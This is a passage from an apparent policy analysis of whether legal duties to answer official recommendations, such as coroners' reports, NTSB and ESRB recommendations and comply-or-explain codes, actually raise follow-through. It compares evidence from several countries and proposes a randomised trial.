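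A small national body would have to be selective. If each report still goes to about 1.4 recipients, as in 2011, the 654 reports of 2025 should have produced about 900 replies, on everything from road signs to psychiatric care. By comparison, the NTSB, which has engineers and decades of practice, issued 131 new recommendations that year, all about transport. The national body could chase every missing reply but examine in depth only the concerns that several coroners had raised. It should also sit outside the Ministry of Justice, given the ministry's own record on the first list.

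The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can't order an agency to act, but it follows up persistently. It keeps a record of every open recommendation and writes to the head of each department about those that matter most. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter GAO sent to Wright on 2 July 2026, reported that his department had 270 open recommendations, 24 of them priorities, and had implemented five priority recommendations since April 2025. The department had implemented 73% of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government.

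Eight days later Lee told Congress that the same department had met none of its outstanding commitments to the DNFSB. This doesn't prove that the department treats the GAO better. The 73% concerns recommendations from about 2021, many of which the department may have carried out before relations with the DNFSB broke down. The GAO's recommendations may also be easier to follow, since improving a cost estimate doesn't slow the production of plutonium parts. Still, the GAO works directly for Congress, which funds the department, so the department has good reason to respond to it. A British body that reported to Parliament would have some of the same influence.

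#### Hearings

Legislators can also call an addressee that has not replied, or has refused to act, to explain itself in person. Organisations probably fear this remedy most, because a minister or chief executive can't leave the answer to a solicitor. It doesn't require a coroner to enforce anything, and it suits refusals as well as silence because legislators can question whether the reasons are good.

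Nobody can rely on legislative scrutiny. The House of Commons Justice Committee took evidence on the coroner service in January 2024, including from the then Chief Coroner and his two deputies. The inquiry ended when Parliament was dissolved before the July election, and the committee never published a final report. Its chairman only sent the minister a letter summarising its preliminary findings. Under the nuclear safety law in the United States, the Secretary's refusals go to six committees, but none of them has to hold a hearing.

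It would help if a committee reviewed the non-response list on a fixed date each year, wrote to every organisation on it and called in those that still did not answer. For the June 2026 list, the committee would have written to Cornwall Council, NHS England, the government's purchasing agency and one hospital trust.

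## Using comply-or-explain rules

Comply-or-explain rules make compliance the default, and an addressee that departs from it is expected to give reasons. The rules take two forms. The first is a standing code for a whole class of organisations, each of which reports its departures from the code every year. Companies listed in London have worked under one since the 1990s. The second is a recommendation from an official body to a particular addressee, which must act on it or give reasons. After the 2008 crisis, legislators gave several financial stability bodies the power to make such recommendations, including the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council.

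### The code for British companies

In December 1992 a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of practice for company boards. Several large British companies had recently collapsed soon after publishing healthy-looking accounts. The committee recommended, for example, that no one person should have unchecked power over a company's decisions. The London Stock Exchange then required listed companies to say whether they complied with the code and to give reasons for any departure. The committee preferred this to legislation partly because it feared that a statute would encourage boards to follow the letter of the rules rather than the spirit.

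The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and accountants, now maintains the code. Under the code, a company's explanation should give the background, a clear rationale and the effect of what the company has done instead. If the departure is temporary, the company should also say when it expects to conform. This is more than English law requires of the recipient of a coroner's report, who doesn't have to describe the effect of doing something else.

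In a well-known test of comply-or-explain, the retailer Marks & Spencer announced in 2008 that its chief executive, Sir Stuart Rose, would also become chairman, although the code said that one person should not hold both jobs. Legal & General, a large shareholder, objected publicly. The company wrote to shareholders explaining that it needed time to find a successor, and offered safeguards, including a yearly vote on Rose's position. At the annual meeting in July, holders of roughly a fifth of the shares voted against him or abstained. He kept both jobs until a new chief executive arrived in 2010, about a year earlier than the company had planned.

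The rule worked much as Cadbury intended. Marks & Spencer could depart from the code, but it had to defend the decision to people who could remove its directors, and it made concessions. However, the company was famous, the departure was easy to understand, and the press followed the dispute for months.

### Whether investors police explanations

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the listing rules, can act against a company that leaves out the statement, but it leaves shareholders to judge whether the company's reasons are good. The argument for this is that shareholders have money at stake, can question the chairman and can vote against directors. A regulator would probably apply one standard to very different companies, and boards would write whatever satisfied it.

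In *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud compared the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 with the UK's corporate governance code and assessed the reasons companies gave for each departure. By 2004 more than half of the companies complied with every provision studied, up from about a tenth in 1998. But companies gave no reason in about one in six cases of non-compliance, and many of the reasons given were standard phrases that could have come from any company. The researchers concluded that companies followed the spirit of the code poorly and that shareholders were not monitoring them effectively.

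The study is out of date because the code has changed several times since 2004. It may also understate how much companies explained. Large investors meet company chairmen in private, and some may have heard a full explanation that never reached the annual report. But small shareholders, employees and customers had only the annual report, and could not know whether anyone had heard a fuller explanation.

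Fewer investors may now be in a position to assess companies' explanations. According to the Office for National Statistics, British pension funds and insurers held about half of the UK's quoted shares in the early 1990s. By 2022 they held around 4%, while overseas investors held more than half. A fund that owns a small part of several thousand companies has little reason to read one company's explanation about its audit committee. Many funds rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote and apply their own checklists. An unusual but sensible arrangement can fail such a checklist, which gives a company a reason to comply instead of explaining.

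Investors seem to accept poor explanations when business is good. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied persistent non-compliers among the largest British companies in 2006, and found signs that investors tolerated departures when the share price had done well, apparently judging the results rather than the reasons. This makes some sense for investors, but it would be dangerous when judging safety. A hospital or an airline can run a serious risk for years without an accident, so a good record would excuse a bad explanation until the accident happened. Investors also lose money when a company fails, but they don't bear most of the harm when a product kills someone.

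There is also good evidence that companies comply mechanically. The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year, and in early 2020 its chief executive criticised companies for box-ticking at the expense of effective governance. The FRC later found that some companies claimed full compliance although other pages of the same annual reports showed departures. In February 2021 it published guidance on writing better explanations and reassured companies that a departure from the code was not a failure, which suggests that boards did not feel free to explain. Nearly thirty years after Cadbury, companies were following the letter of a voluntary code for much the same reasons he had expected them to follow the letter of a statute.

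### Recommendations to financial regulators

Recommendations addressed to specific recipients avoid some of these problems because the issuer knows what it asked for and can itself read the answer. The three financial stability bodies use different wording.

| Issuer | Who must answer | What they must do | Deadline | Are the reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | EU institutions, member states and financial authorities | Report their actions and "substantiate any inaction" | Set in each recommendation | Not automatically |
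| Financial Policy Committee | The two main UK financial regulators, when the Committee invokes the duty | Act, or say how far they have not acted and why | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | Yes, unless publication is against the public interest |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | US financial regulators | Impose the standards, or similar ones the Council accepts, or explain | 90 days to explain | The law does not require it |

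None of these duties binds a bank or an investment fund, even one that creates the risk. Only the authority that supervises it has to explain itself to the body that issued the warning or recommendation.

#### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for risks to the European Union's financial system as a whole. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) lets it issue warnings, which identify a risk, and recommendations, which also propose a remedy. An addressee must answer a recommendation but not a warning, so the ESRB cannot require a reply when it sees a risk but doesn't yet know what to do about it. English coroners, by contrast, state a concern without a remedy, and the recipient must still answer.

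The addressee reports its response to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU, the European Commission and the ESRB. If the ESRB decides that the addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it confidentially informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisory authorities. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that decision, and the addressee may ask to take part.

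The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can publish a recommendation only if two-thirds of the votes cast on its General Board are in favour, and it must tell the Council early enough for the Council to react. Addressees also get advance notice, and may publish their own reasons once the recommendation is public. The ESRB's *Recommendations* acknowledges that disclosure can help foster compliance. Caution about publishing is understandable because a public statement that a country's banks are fragile could make depositors withdraw their money. But the rule also gives governments a chance to object to publication even when a recommendation might embarrass them but poses no danger to depositors.

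#### The Bank of England

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, the comply-or-explain duty applies to a Financial Policy Committee recommendation only if it is made to the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Committee states that the duty applies. The Committee can also make recommendations to the Treasury or anyone else, but they don't have to act or explain. Its recommendations to the two regulators can cover a type of firm but not a named firm.

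The regulator must act or notify the Committee of "the extent to which it has not acted" and its reasons. This wording covers partial compliance, which the English rule on replies to coroners handles badly. In most regimes only the recipient has to justify itself, but here the Committee must also give its reasons, with an estimate of the costs and benefits where practicable. It must also regularly review whether to withdraw old recommendations.

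The Bank publishes a record of each Committee meeting within six weeks, and the record must include any refusal received since the previous meeting. The Committee can withhold information if publishing it on time would be against the public interest, but must then consider setting the earliest date for release. Issuers who handle dangerous information could copy this rule, because a delay with a set date is easier to challenge than a decision not to publish.

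The Committee can also issue binding directions on certain matters that the Treasury has specified. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, it must itself reply in writing to Treasury recommendations and give reasons if it doesn't intend to follow them. The Treasury publishes the reply and lays it before Parliament.

#### The US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommend tougher standards for a risky financial activity. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its other voting members are mainly the heads of the financial regulators. The Council must first consult the regulators concerned and invite public comment. The regulator then has to impose the standards, or similar ones the Council finds acceptable, or explain in writing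 within 90 days why it will not. The Council reports to Congress any failure to impose the standards.

The effect of a comply-or-explain rule depends heavily on what triggers the duty to explain. Under an older provision elsewhere in the U.S. Code, a separate council of bank regulators makes recommendations, and an agency must submit its reasons only if it finds a recommendation unacceptable. An agency that approves of a recommendation but does nothing does not have to explain why.

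The Council has used section 120 only once in 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The case concerned money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts and which suffered a run in 2008. In August 2012 Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shelved a plan to reform them because three of her fellow commissioners would not support it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012) reports that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Council to take up the matter. The Council published *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) that November.

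The SEC chair alone casts the agency's vote on the Council, even though a commission runs the agency. Schapiro could therefore support on the Council a reform that she couldn't get through her own commission. If the Council had made the recommendation final, the commissioners would have had 90 days to adopt something similar or explain their refusal. Instead, under a new chair, the SEC proposed its own rules in 2013 and adopted them in 2014, so the Council never finalized its recommendation and the 90 days never started.

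The threat of section 120 may have influenced the commissioners, but the SEC also had new members and new research by then. Like the FAA's order on the DC-10, the result is easy to credit to the wrong cause. A fair objection to the procedure is that it lets the Treasury Secretary pressure agencies that Congress meant to be independent, and an agency may reasonably refuse a recommendation on those grounds.

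The Financial Stability Oversight Council may soon make more use of recommendations. In March 2026 it proposed guidance that would prioritize addressing risky activities, which section 120 covers, over designating individual firms for stricter supervision. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting described the guidance as still unfinished.

### How the ESRB grades answers

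The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) grades every response to its recommendations. Its *Summary Compliance Report* (2026), published in January, sets out the grading method and applies it to a September 2019 recommendation about foreign bank branches. When a bank from one country runs a large branch in another, the host country's authorities may need information that only the bank's home authorities hold. The ESRB asked 31 authorities to share that information when another authority made a reasoned request, and to sign memoranda of understanding for doing so. It asked the European Commission to remove legal obstacles and the European Banking Authority (EBA) to issue guidelines and monitor the exchanges.

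Five assessors read the answers, with two checking each one, and as a rule nobody graded their own country. They gave each action one of five grades, from "fully compliant", worth 1, to "non-compliant", worth 0. They graded inaction as either sufficiently explained, worth 1 like full compliance, or insufficiently explained, worth 0. They then weighted the marks for each request and converted the total back into a grade.

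When the assessors began, eight of the 33 addressees, including the Commission and the EBA, had not sent in their reporting forms. The ESRB had extended the Commission's deadline by roughly two and a half years and the EBA's by roughly eighteen months. Addressees with low provisional grades could explain further, and every one that did so received a higher grade.

In the final grades, thirty addressees were fully compliant and the other three had sufficiently explained their inaction. The results for individual requests look less favorable.

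| Request | Addressees | Acted | Sufficiently explained inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information about branches | 31 authorities | 4 | 27 |
| Sign memoranda of understanding | 31 authorities | 27 | 4 |
| Review EU law and remove obstacles | Commission | 1 | 0 |
| Issue guidelines | EBA | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor the exchanges | EBA | 1, largely | 0 |

Only two exchanges of information, involving four authorities, took place for the purpose the ESRB had in mind. Another 24 authorities were graded fully compliant overall because they had memoranda and a sufficient explanation for not exchanging anything. Most of them had sent nothing because nobody had asked, not because they had refused. Host authorities said that they already had the information they needed or had no branch large enough to matter, and only half of the 31 authorities had identified a branch that was. These explanations may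 well be true, but it would be clearer to grade such cases "not applicable" so that readers didn't mistake an unused arrangement for a working one.

The EBA's grade depended heavily on whether the assessors accepted its reasons for not issuing guidelines. They did, so it scored the full 0.7 for the guidelines, which made up 70% of the mark, and 0.225 for largely complying with the request to monitor. Its total of 0.925 was above the 0.9 needed to count as fully compliant. If they had rejected its reasons, it would have scored 0.225 and been "materially non-compliant".

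The EBA argued that few exchanges took place, that nobody had reported obstacles and that the existing rules worked smoothly. The assessors agreed, and added that unnecessary guidelines would conflict with the effort to simplify regulation. These are specific reasons that another body can check. But the first assessment, in 2021, had partly attributed the small number of exchanges to the lack of EBA guidelines, and the EBA was now citing that number as a reason not to write them. Most host authorities later said they had no need for more information, which supports the EBA, but the assessors were relying on the authorities' own accounts of what they needed.

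The ESRB's assessors are peers of the addressees. Most of the voting members of its General Board are central bank governors, and a committee of national representatives endorsed the assessment team. Peers understand the subject and can tell a real reason from an excuse, but they may be reluctant to fail each other. The high grades don't prove leniency, because this request was undemanding and cost little to meet. An issuer copying the method should still include at least one assessor from outside the profession, and publish separate totals for addressees that acted and addressees that explained.

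### When an explanation is better evidence than compliance

A good explanation sometimes tells a reader more about safety than compliance does. In the ESRB's case, most authorities got full marks for having memoranda, but these were not specifically about this kind of information, and the assessors found no concrete evidence that anyone had used them to share it. Some authorities without a memorandum explained that they already had the legal power to share information freely. A reader can check that explanation against national law, and it is a better reason to expect the information to be shared than a signed general agreement.

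Explanations are most useful when organisations can achieve the purpose of a required measure in different ways. A company that explains why its chairman has stayed longer than the code recommends, and who now checks his decisions, has at least considered the danger, while one that complies may only have copied other companies. In a separate study of the same British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those departing from the code for valid reasons outperformed those that complied with everything. This supports the point only weakly, because successful companies may have been more confident about departing from the code, and profits do not measure safety.

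Compliance is better evidence than an explanation when the measure itself removes the danger. An explanation for leaving a lock off the DC-10's cargo door could not have protected passengers as well as the lock. Compliance is also better evidence when a mistake would be irreversible or when only the addressee judges whether its alternative works. A standing code assumes that practitioners broadly agree on good practice, and the lack of such agreement among AI developers would be an obstacle to writing one for them.

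An explanation therefore needs to cover the rule's purpose, how the addressee achieves that purpose by other means, and what would show that it had failed. The EBA's answer nearly meets this standard. If host authorities begin to report that they can't get the information they need, the EBA's reasons no longer hold and it should write the guidelines. A board's statement that it considers its present arrangements appropriate can never be proved wrong. Readers should take such a statement, like the vague replies to coroners in Victoria, as a sign that little has been done.

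## Testing whether the duty raises follow-through

The main argument for a duty to respond is that addressees will carry out more of what issuers recommend. To test this, researchers have to compare follow-through under the duty with follow-through on similar recommendations, to similar addressees, without it. If hospitals act on 60% of coroners' recommendations whether or not they must reply, the duty has not increased follow-through. A low rate under the duty doesn't prove that it failed, because the rate might have been even lower without it.

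Nobody seems to have published a comparison that meets this standard. The available evidence is figures from places with the duty and places without it, and the records of a few American issuers that write both to recipients who have the duty and to recipients who don't.

### What addressees did in Victoria

The most detailed figures cover the first 33 months of Victoria's duty, from November 2009 to July 2012. Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, asked organisations directly what they had done, because the written replies can be unclear. They contacted each one at least six months after the coroner's findings, and 13 months after on average.

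In that period coroners sent recommendations to 228 recipients, counting an organisation again for each new case. The researchers invited 153 of them. They left out 13 that had received recommendations by mistake and 22 where the right person had already completed two surveys. Three organisations, which together had received recommendations in 34 cases, refused in advance. Only recipients that had already replied to the coroner were eligible, so the survey leaves out anyone who ignored the duty altogether.

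Ninety recipients completed the survey, reporting on 164 recommendations that arose from 86 deaths. Most of the recipients were regulators, government departments or hospitals. Five were private companies, so the researchers evidently took the duty to cover at least some private bodies, though the wording of the Act leaves this unclear.

| What the organisation reported | Recommendations | Share |
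|---|---|---|
| It implemented the action because the coroner recommended it | 60 | 37% |
| It took the action for other reasons (supplanted) | 59 | 36% |
| It did not take the action (rejected) | 45 | 27% |

The researchers write in their discussion that organisations rejected "just over one third" of the recommendations, but their results show 27%, which is the figure to quote. The 37% is slightly generous because nine of its 60 recommendations were ones where the organisation had decided to act but was still considering how. Without those nine, the share falls to 31%.

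Sixty organisations that had implemented a recommendation rated how important various reasons were for doing so. Preventing death or injury was important to 56 of them, and the damage to their reputation if they did nothing was important to 37. For 31 (52%), it was important that their reply was mandatory and would appear online. Legal consequences were important to 25.

The 52% is the survey's most direct evidence for the duty, but it is weak. Respondents could rate several reasons as important, so an organisation that would have acted anyway could truthfully include the public reply. Depending on how many of the 31 cases the duty decided, it produced action on between 0% and 19% of the 164 recommendations, and the survey doesn't show where in that range the effect lies. Some respondents may also have been unwilling to admit that they acted because people were watching.

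Organisations called 18 of the 45 rejected recommendations logistically unworkable, 16 irrelevant to their work, 11 too expensive and only three unclear. The researchers did not check these claims, so some organisations may have rejected good advice for poor reasons. The researchers suggest that coroners tend to consider the benefit to society as a whole, while the organisation has to pay for the change and may be at a disadvantage to competitors who don't.

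Of the 60 implemented recommendations, 36 led to training or education and 28 to new policies or procedures, with some leading to both. Only five led to changes in equipment or products. Half of the recipients thought the recommendations they received would be effective in preventing death and injury.

The duty was fairly cheap for most recipients. Twenty of the 90 estimated that preparing their reply cost nothing, and 71 put the cost below 20,000 Australian dollars, though one spent more than 100,000. Carrying out the recommendations cost more. Of the 74 recipients that carried out at least some, 42 estimated the cost at under 50,000 dollars and one at over a million.

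Sutherland and colleagues state that their study "was not an evaluation" of the duty. They treat the 37% and 36% as upper limits, because organisations may have exaggerated how responsive they were, and the 27% as a lower limit.

### Counting supplanted recommendations

The success rate in Victoria depends mostly on what one does with the 59 supplanted recommendations.

| Treatment of supplanted recommendations | Calculation | Rate |
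|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 60 of 164 | 37% |
| Left out | 60 of 105 | 57% |
| Counted as successes | 119 of 164 | 73% |

The 73% is the best guide to whether anyone has dealt with the hazards. The 37% estimates how often the recommendation itself made the difference, according to the organisations. The 57% describes what organisations do when they receive a recommendation that still needs action. An official defending the system could quote the 73% and a critic the 37%, but neither figure measures the effect of the duty.

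The 37% also understates coroners' influence. Organisations said the coroner's investigation had prompted 12 of the 59 supplanted actions, and the expectation of a recommendation six. They could choose more than one prompt, so the coroner had some influence on between 12 and 18 of these actions. Adding these to the 60 gives a rate between 44% and 48%. But this is an effect of having an inquest, and organisations might have reacted the same way without a duty to reply.

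The most common prompt was an internal investigation, for 28 of the 59, followed by the death itself, for 24. Organisations had plenty of time to act first, because coroners issued their recommendations an average of 35 months after the death. The researchers suggest that this delay explains some of the supplanting, but their figures give little support to this, since the average wait was 34 months for supplanted recommendations and 35 for the others. Perhaps any organisation that was going to act without a coroner's recommendation would do so within three years.

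Coroners may also not have known what had changed. Only 53 of the 90 recipients had a chance to give the coroner information, and 40 thought the coroner had taken their views into account. If coroners didn't know, asking each organisation what it had done since the death would remove many unnecessary recommendations and make the rate easier to interpret.

### Places without the duty

The obvious comparison is with Victoria before November 2009. A 2008 national study by Watterson and his colleagues covered 484 recommendations from 185 cases in seven Australian states and territories. Civil Liberties Australia gives the share that authorities carried out in each state or territory.

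| State or territory | Law requiring some response | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | Yes | 70% |
| Northern Territory | Yes | 65% |
| South Australia | Yes | 52% |
| Western Australia | No | 50% |
| New South Wales | No | 48% |
| Tasmania | No | 41% |
| Victoria | No | 27% |

Follow-through averages 62% in the three jurisdictions with a duty and 42% in the other four, but this is weaker evidence for a duty than it first appears. South Australia, which has a duty, is barely ahead of Western Australia, which does not. The territories that lead the table have small governments, where a coroner's letter passes through fewer people to reach someone who can act on it. The three laws also differed in how many recommendations they covered.

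Missing information probably inflates the gap as well. Watterson, Brown and McKenzie (2008), in *Coronial reform and preventing Indigenous death*, concluded that Australia had no uniform system for reporting whether agencies had implemented recommendations. An agency that must reply to coroners is more likely to keep a record of what it did. If two agencies have done equally well and a researcher asks both what they did, the one with the record will seem to have done better.

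This problem is large for Victoria. According to Sutherland and colleagues, the 2008 study found that organisations there had accepted 39% of recommendations in full or in part, but it could not establish what had happened to another 34%. The remaining 27% are known to have failed, yet Civil Liberties Australia gives 27% as Victoria's success rate. The reviewer may have copied the wrong number, or 27% may count only full implementation.

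The similar rates before and after the duty, 39% and 37%, don't show that it achieved nothing. The earlier rate could be anywhere from 39% to 73%, because the outcomes of about a third of the recommendations are unknown. The earlier study also gives no criteria for counting a recommendation as carried out. If it counted action taken for other reasons, the comparable later figure is 73%, and the gain could be anywhere from zero to 34 points.

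Queensland, which the 2008 study left out, reviewed its own public agencies in 2006 and found that they had fully or partly implemented 68% of coroners' recommendations. The review did not separate action taken before a recommendation from action taken afterwards, so the comparable figure for Victoria is again 73%. The review covered only public agencies and counted partial implementation, and these differences could easily explain the five-point gap.

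New Zealand offers a third comparison. *Harnessing the Full Potential of Coroners' Recommendations* (Mok, 2014), a law student's research paper, followed up 154 recommendations from cases mostly decided in 2012 and early 2013, when nobody in New Zealand had to respond to coroners' recommendations. Organisations had substantively implemented 57%, and had partly implemented or planned to consult further on another 17%. The total of 74% is one point above Victoria's. Because the samples are small, chance alone means the duty could have lowered follow-through by about 11 points or raised it by about 8.

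Mok's sample included 24 findings that the justice ministry had listed as of public interest, and these probably received more attention than usual. She obtained most of her information from government bodies under the freedom of information law, and several organisations did not reply.

Her cases help show where a duty might matter. Some recommendations failed because nobody had sent them to the right body, or because officials had lost them. One coroner asked the consumer affairs minister to license the hire of stud and bolt guns, which the minister had no power to do. In several road deaths the coroner wrote only to the "relevant roading authority". A duty to reply would have exposed these mistakes within months.

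But officials could also give full reasons for refusing a recommendation when nobody required them to. After a disqualified driver killed Debbie Ashton, a coroner suggested that driving bans should normally start when an offender leaves prison. The transport ministry answered that tracking release dates would need a computer system costing NZ$300,000 to NZ$400,000, and that judges in about 60% of such cases already imposed bans longer than the prison term. A duty to respond would probably not have produced a better explanation, although it might have made this one easier for the public to find.

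### Addressees who must reply and addressees who need not

Comparing states or countries doesn't separate the effect of the duty from the effects of their other differences. A better test is to compare recipients who must respond with recipients who don't have to, when both get recommendations from the same issuer, because the same investigators write the recommendations and judge the responses.

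The NTSB is one such issuer, since the law requires only the transport department to answer its recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) gives acceptance rates for each agency up to 2 January 2009. The underlying counts show that the Board at the time counted a recommendation as accepted if the addressee had completed acceptable action or had an acceptable plan, so the rates include some action that was only planned. The Board left out recommendations that it had reconsidered, that events had overtaken, or that were still awaiting a reply.

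The Board did not publish an acceptance rate for the unbound addressees, but we can estimate it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Issued by Mode* (2009) lists 12,916 recommendations, of which about 5,040 went to neither the department nor the Coast Guard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 82.2% for all addressees at the end of 2008. If the Board left out the same proportion of recommendations for unbound addressees as for the department, the unbound addressees' rate was about 85%.

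| Addressee | Bound to reply | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transport department and its agencies | Yes | 81.7% |
| Coast Guard | Until it left the department in 2003 | 72.6% |
| Everyone else | No | about 85% |

The 85% would be a little lower if the Board counted some recommendations once for each of many recipients. But the department and the Coast Guard were both below the overall rate of 82.2%, so all other recipients together must have been above it, however many there were. Recipients with no duty to respond therefore did at least as well as those with one.

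The duty may still be useful. The Board often asks regulators for new rules, while it may ask a company only to correct a manual. A company whose product has just killed people also has to worry about lawsuits and customers. The Board also requests replies from addressees who aren't legally bound to respond, so the comparison is between a legal duty and a request from a well-known federal agency.

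Rates also vary much more among the agencies that must respond than between recipients with and without that duty. The Federal Highway Administration and the agency responsible for vehicle safety both had rates of 89%, while the Federal Railroad Administration's was 76%, although all three had the same legal duty. The kind of request, the cost and the attitude of the agency's leaders evidently matter more than whether a response is compulsory.

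#### Comparing replies to the same accident

A researcher could remove some of these differences by comparing recipients of recommendations from the same accident. On 24 March 2023, a natural gas explosion at the R.M. Palmer chocolate factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killed seven employees. The NTSB says it made 18 new recommendations to a dozen kinds of recipient in its March 2025 report. Only the federal pipeline regulator, which is part of the transport department, had to reply. The other recipients included the workplace safety regulator, the 50 states, several industry associations, the gas company and the factory's owner.

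All of them received recommendations from the same investigation, on the same day and after the same publicity. A comparison across several hundred accidents, matched by type of request, such as rules or training, would be far more informative than the overall rates. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* explains that the database lists transport agencies by standard acronyms, which makes the addressees bound by the duty easy to pick out. It records other names as free text, and these would need sorting by hand. InvestigateTV counted 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, 356 of them to addressees other than the FAA.

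The Board's older records might allow a comparison over time, because they begin several years before the duty. If the duty helped, the FAA's follow-through should have improved more after 1975 than that of airlines and manufacturers, which could still ignore the Board. But the Act that created the duty also took the Board out of the transport department, which may have made its recommendations bolder and its grading stricter.

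#### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a similar arrangement. Under the Clean Air Act, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Secretary of Labor must answer its recommendations in writing within 180 days. Companies, trade associations and standards bodies do not have to answer.

In February 2010 an explosion killed six workers at the Kleen Energy power station in Connecticut, which was under construction. Crews were using natural gas to blow debris out of pipes. The Chemical Safety Board asked both the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, and the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, to act against the practice. The association adopted a new standard the following year. In July 2013 the Board declared OSHA's responses to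 seven recommendations unacceptable, including those on fuel gas.

Here the addressee with no duty to respond acted, while the one with a duty didn't. But writing a voluntary standard is much easier than making a federal regulation, and the two agencies that have the duty have received only a small minority of the Board's recommendations. Comparing overall closure rates for addressees with and without the duty would mostly measure how hard it is to make federal rules.

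OSHA must respond to recommendations from the Chemical Safety Board but not to those from the NTSB, so comparing how often it follows each board's recommendations would test the duty within a single agency. There are probably too few NTSB recommendations to OSHA for a reliable result, and the two boards investigate different accidents, but a researcher could make the comparison from published records in a few weeks.

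GAO data can't show whether a duty to respond raises follow-through, because every federal agency it audits must report to Congress on its recommendations, which leaves no group without the duty for comparison. Agencies have usually implemented between 70% and 80% of the recommendations within four years. The GAO's method is still worth copying. It takes all the recommendations from a single year and counts how many agencies have implemented after a fixed interval, so results from earlier years don't mask recent failures. Rates are comparable only if they use the same interval, and the 73% and 77% in the GAO's 2026 letter to the Department of Energy are five-year rates, which give agencies an extra year to finish.

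### What recipients and reviewers think

Recipients generally like the idea of a duty. Jennifer Moore and Mark Henaghan of the University of Otago interviewed New Zealand coroners and the organisations they write to. Scoop's *Changes suggested to improve Coroners' recommendations* (2013) reports that all the coroners and all but two of the 79 organisations supported compulsory follow-up, provided coroners got more training and support. At the time, 17 coroners shared two researchers.

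In Victoria, 67 of the 90 recipients thought the duty was a good idea, but only 43 expected it to reduce deaths and injuries. Support was higher among those that had implemented a recommendation (47 of 57) than among the others (20 of 33). Good experiences may create support, or cooperative organisations may favour both recommendations and rules about them. An organisation can also approve of a duty because it is easy to satisfy.

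Moore also found that most New Zealand organisations already considered and answered recommendations. Where that is true, a duty to respond can add few replies, so any benefit would have to come mostly from publication or from better replies.

English research can't isolate the duty's effect either, because since 2008 every recipient of a coroner's report has had to answer. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight published analyses of PFD reports related to mental health. Coroners repeatedly raised poor communication between services, incomplete risk assessments and long waits for care. The reviewers found it unclear whether the reports were effective, mainly because nobody tracks what happens afterwards.

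They also treated the recurrence of the same concerns as a sign of limited preventive impact. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the same concern could recur because coroners find it at different hospitals, even if each hospital fixes the problem after its first report. To learn anything from recurrence, one would have to follow the organisations that received reports and compare them with similar ones that didn't. The reviewers give their search period as 2010 to 2013, which is presumably a misprint, since coroners began issuing PFD reports under the present rules only in 2013.

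Some supporters also give reasons for the duty that don't depend on follow-through. UNSW's *Time to act on Aboriginal deaths* (2009) quotes Watterson, Brown and McKenzie's view that any recommendation important enough to make is important enough to answer. Someone who agrees can support the duty out of respect for the dead and their families, even if it doesn't change what organisations do. But Watterson, Brown and McKenzie also predicted that a universal scheme could save many lives, and that claim needs evidence.

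### A trial that could answer the question

The best time to test a duty is when a legislature is about to introduce it and can phase it in. A government that planned to cover every organisation within five years could choose by lottery which ones to cover first. During the trial, the others would receive the same kind of recommendations but would not have to answer them. Nobody would lose existing protection, and coroners could leave urgent dangers out of the trial.

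The lottery should select organisations instead of individual recommendations. A hospital that has to answer half of its letters will probably set up a system for handling all of them, so the duty would also affect the half it wasn't meant to cover. The researchers should first pair similar organisations, such as two district health boards of about the same size, and then draw one from each pair to be placed under the duty. A national ministry has no obvious partner, so the trial would provide little evidence about ministries.

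Coroners should not know which group an organisation is in when they write to it. *Coronial Inquests and Investigative Processes in Queensland* (2013) concluded that the quality and detail of recommendations strongly influenced whether organisations implemented them. A coroner who expected a public reply might write more carefully, and the researchers would mistake the effect of better recommendations for the effect of the duty.

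Three years after each recommendation, inspectors would check whether the organisation had carried out the recommended action or an adequate substitute. They should ask both groups for the same evidence. They should not see the organisations' replies to the recommendations, which would reveal which group each organisation was in and make those with the duty look better documented. They should also not rely on an organisation's own decision that it has finished. *Review finds WA Department of Justice "often prematurely closed coronial recommendations"* (Torre, 2023) describes a report on deaths in custody in which Western Australia's prison inspector found that the authorities often closed coroners' recommendations too early.

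Supplanted recommendations would no longer distort the result, because about as many organisations in each group would have acted for their own reasons. The inspectors could count every completed action, and the difference between the groups would estimate the effect of the duty. Supplanted recommendations would still make the trial less sensitive. If 36% of all recommendations were going to be supplanted anyway, the duty could affect only the other 64%, and would have to raise follow-through among those by about 16 points to produce an overall gain of ten. Coroners could reduce this problem by checking what organisations had already done before writing to them.

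#### How many recommendations it needs

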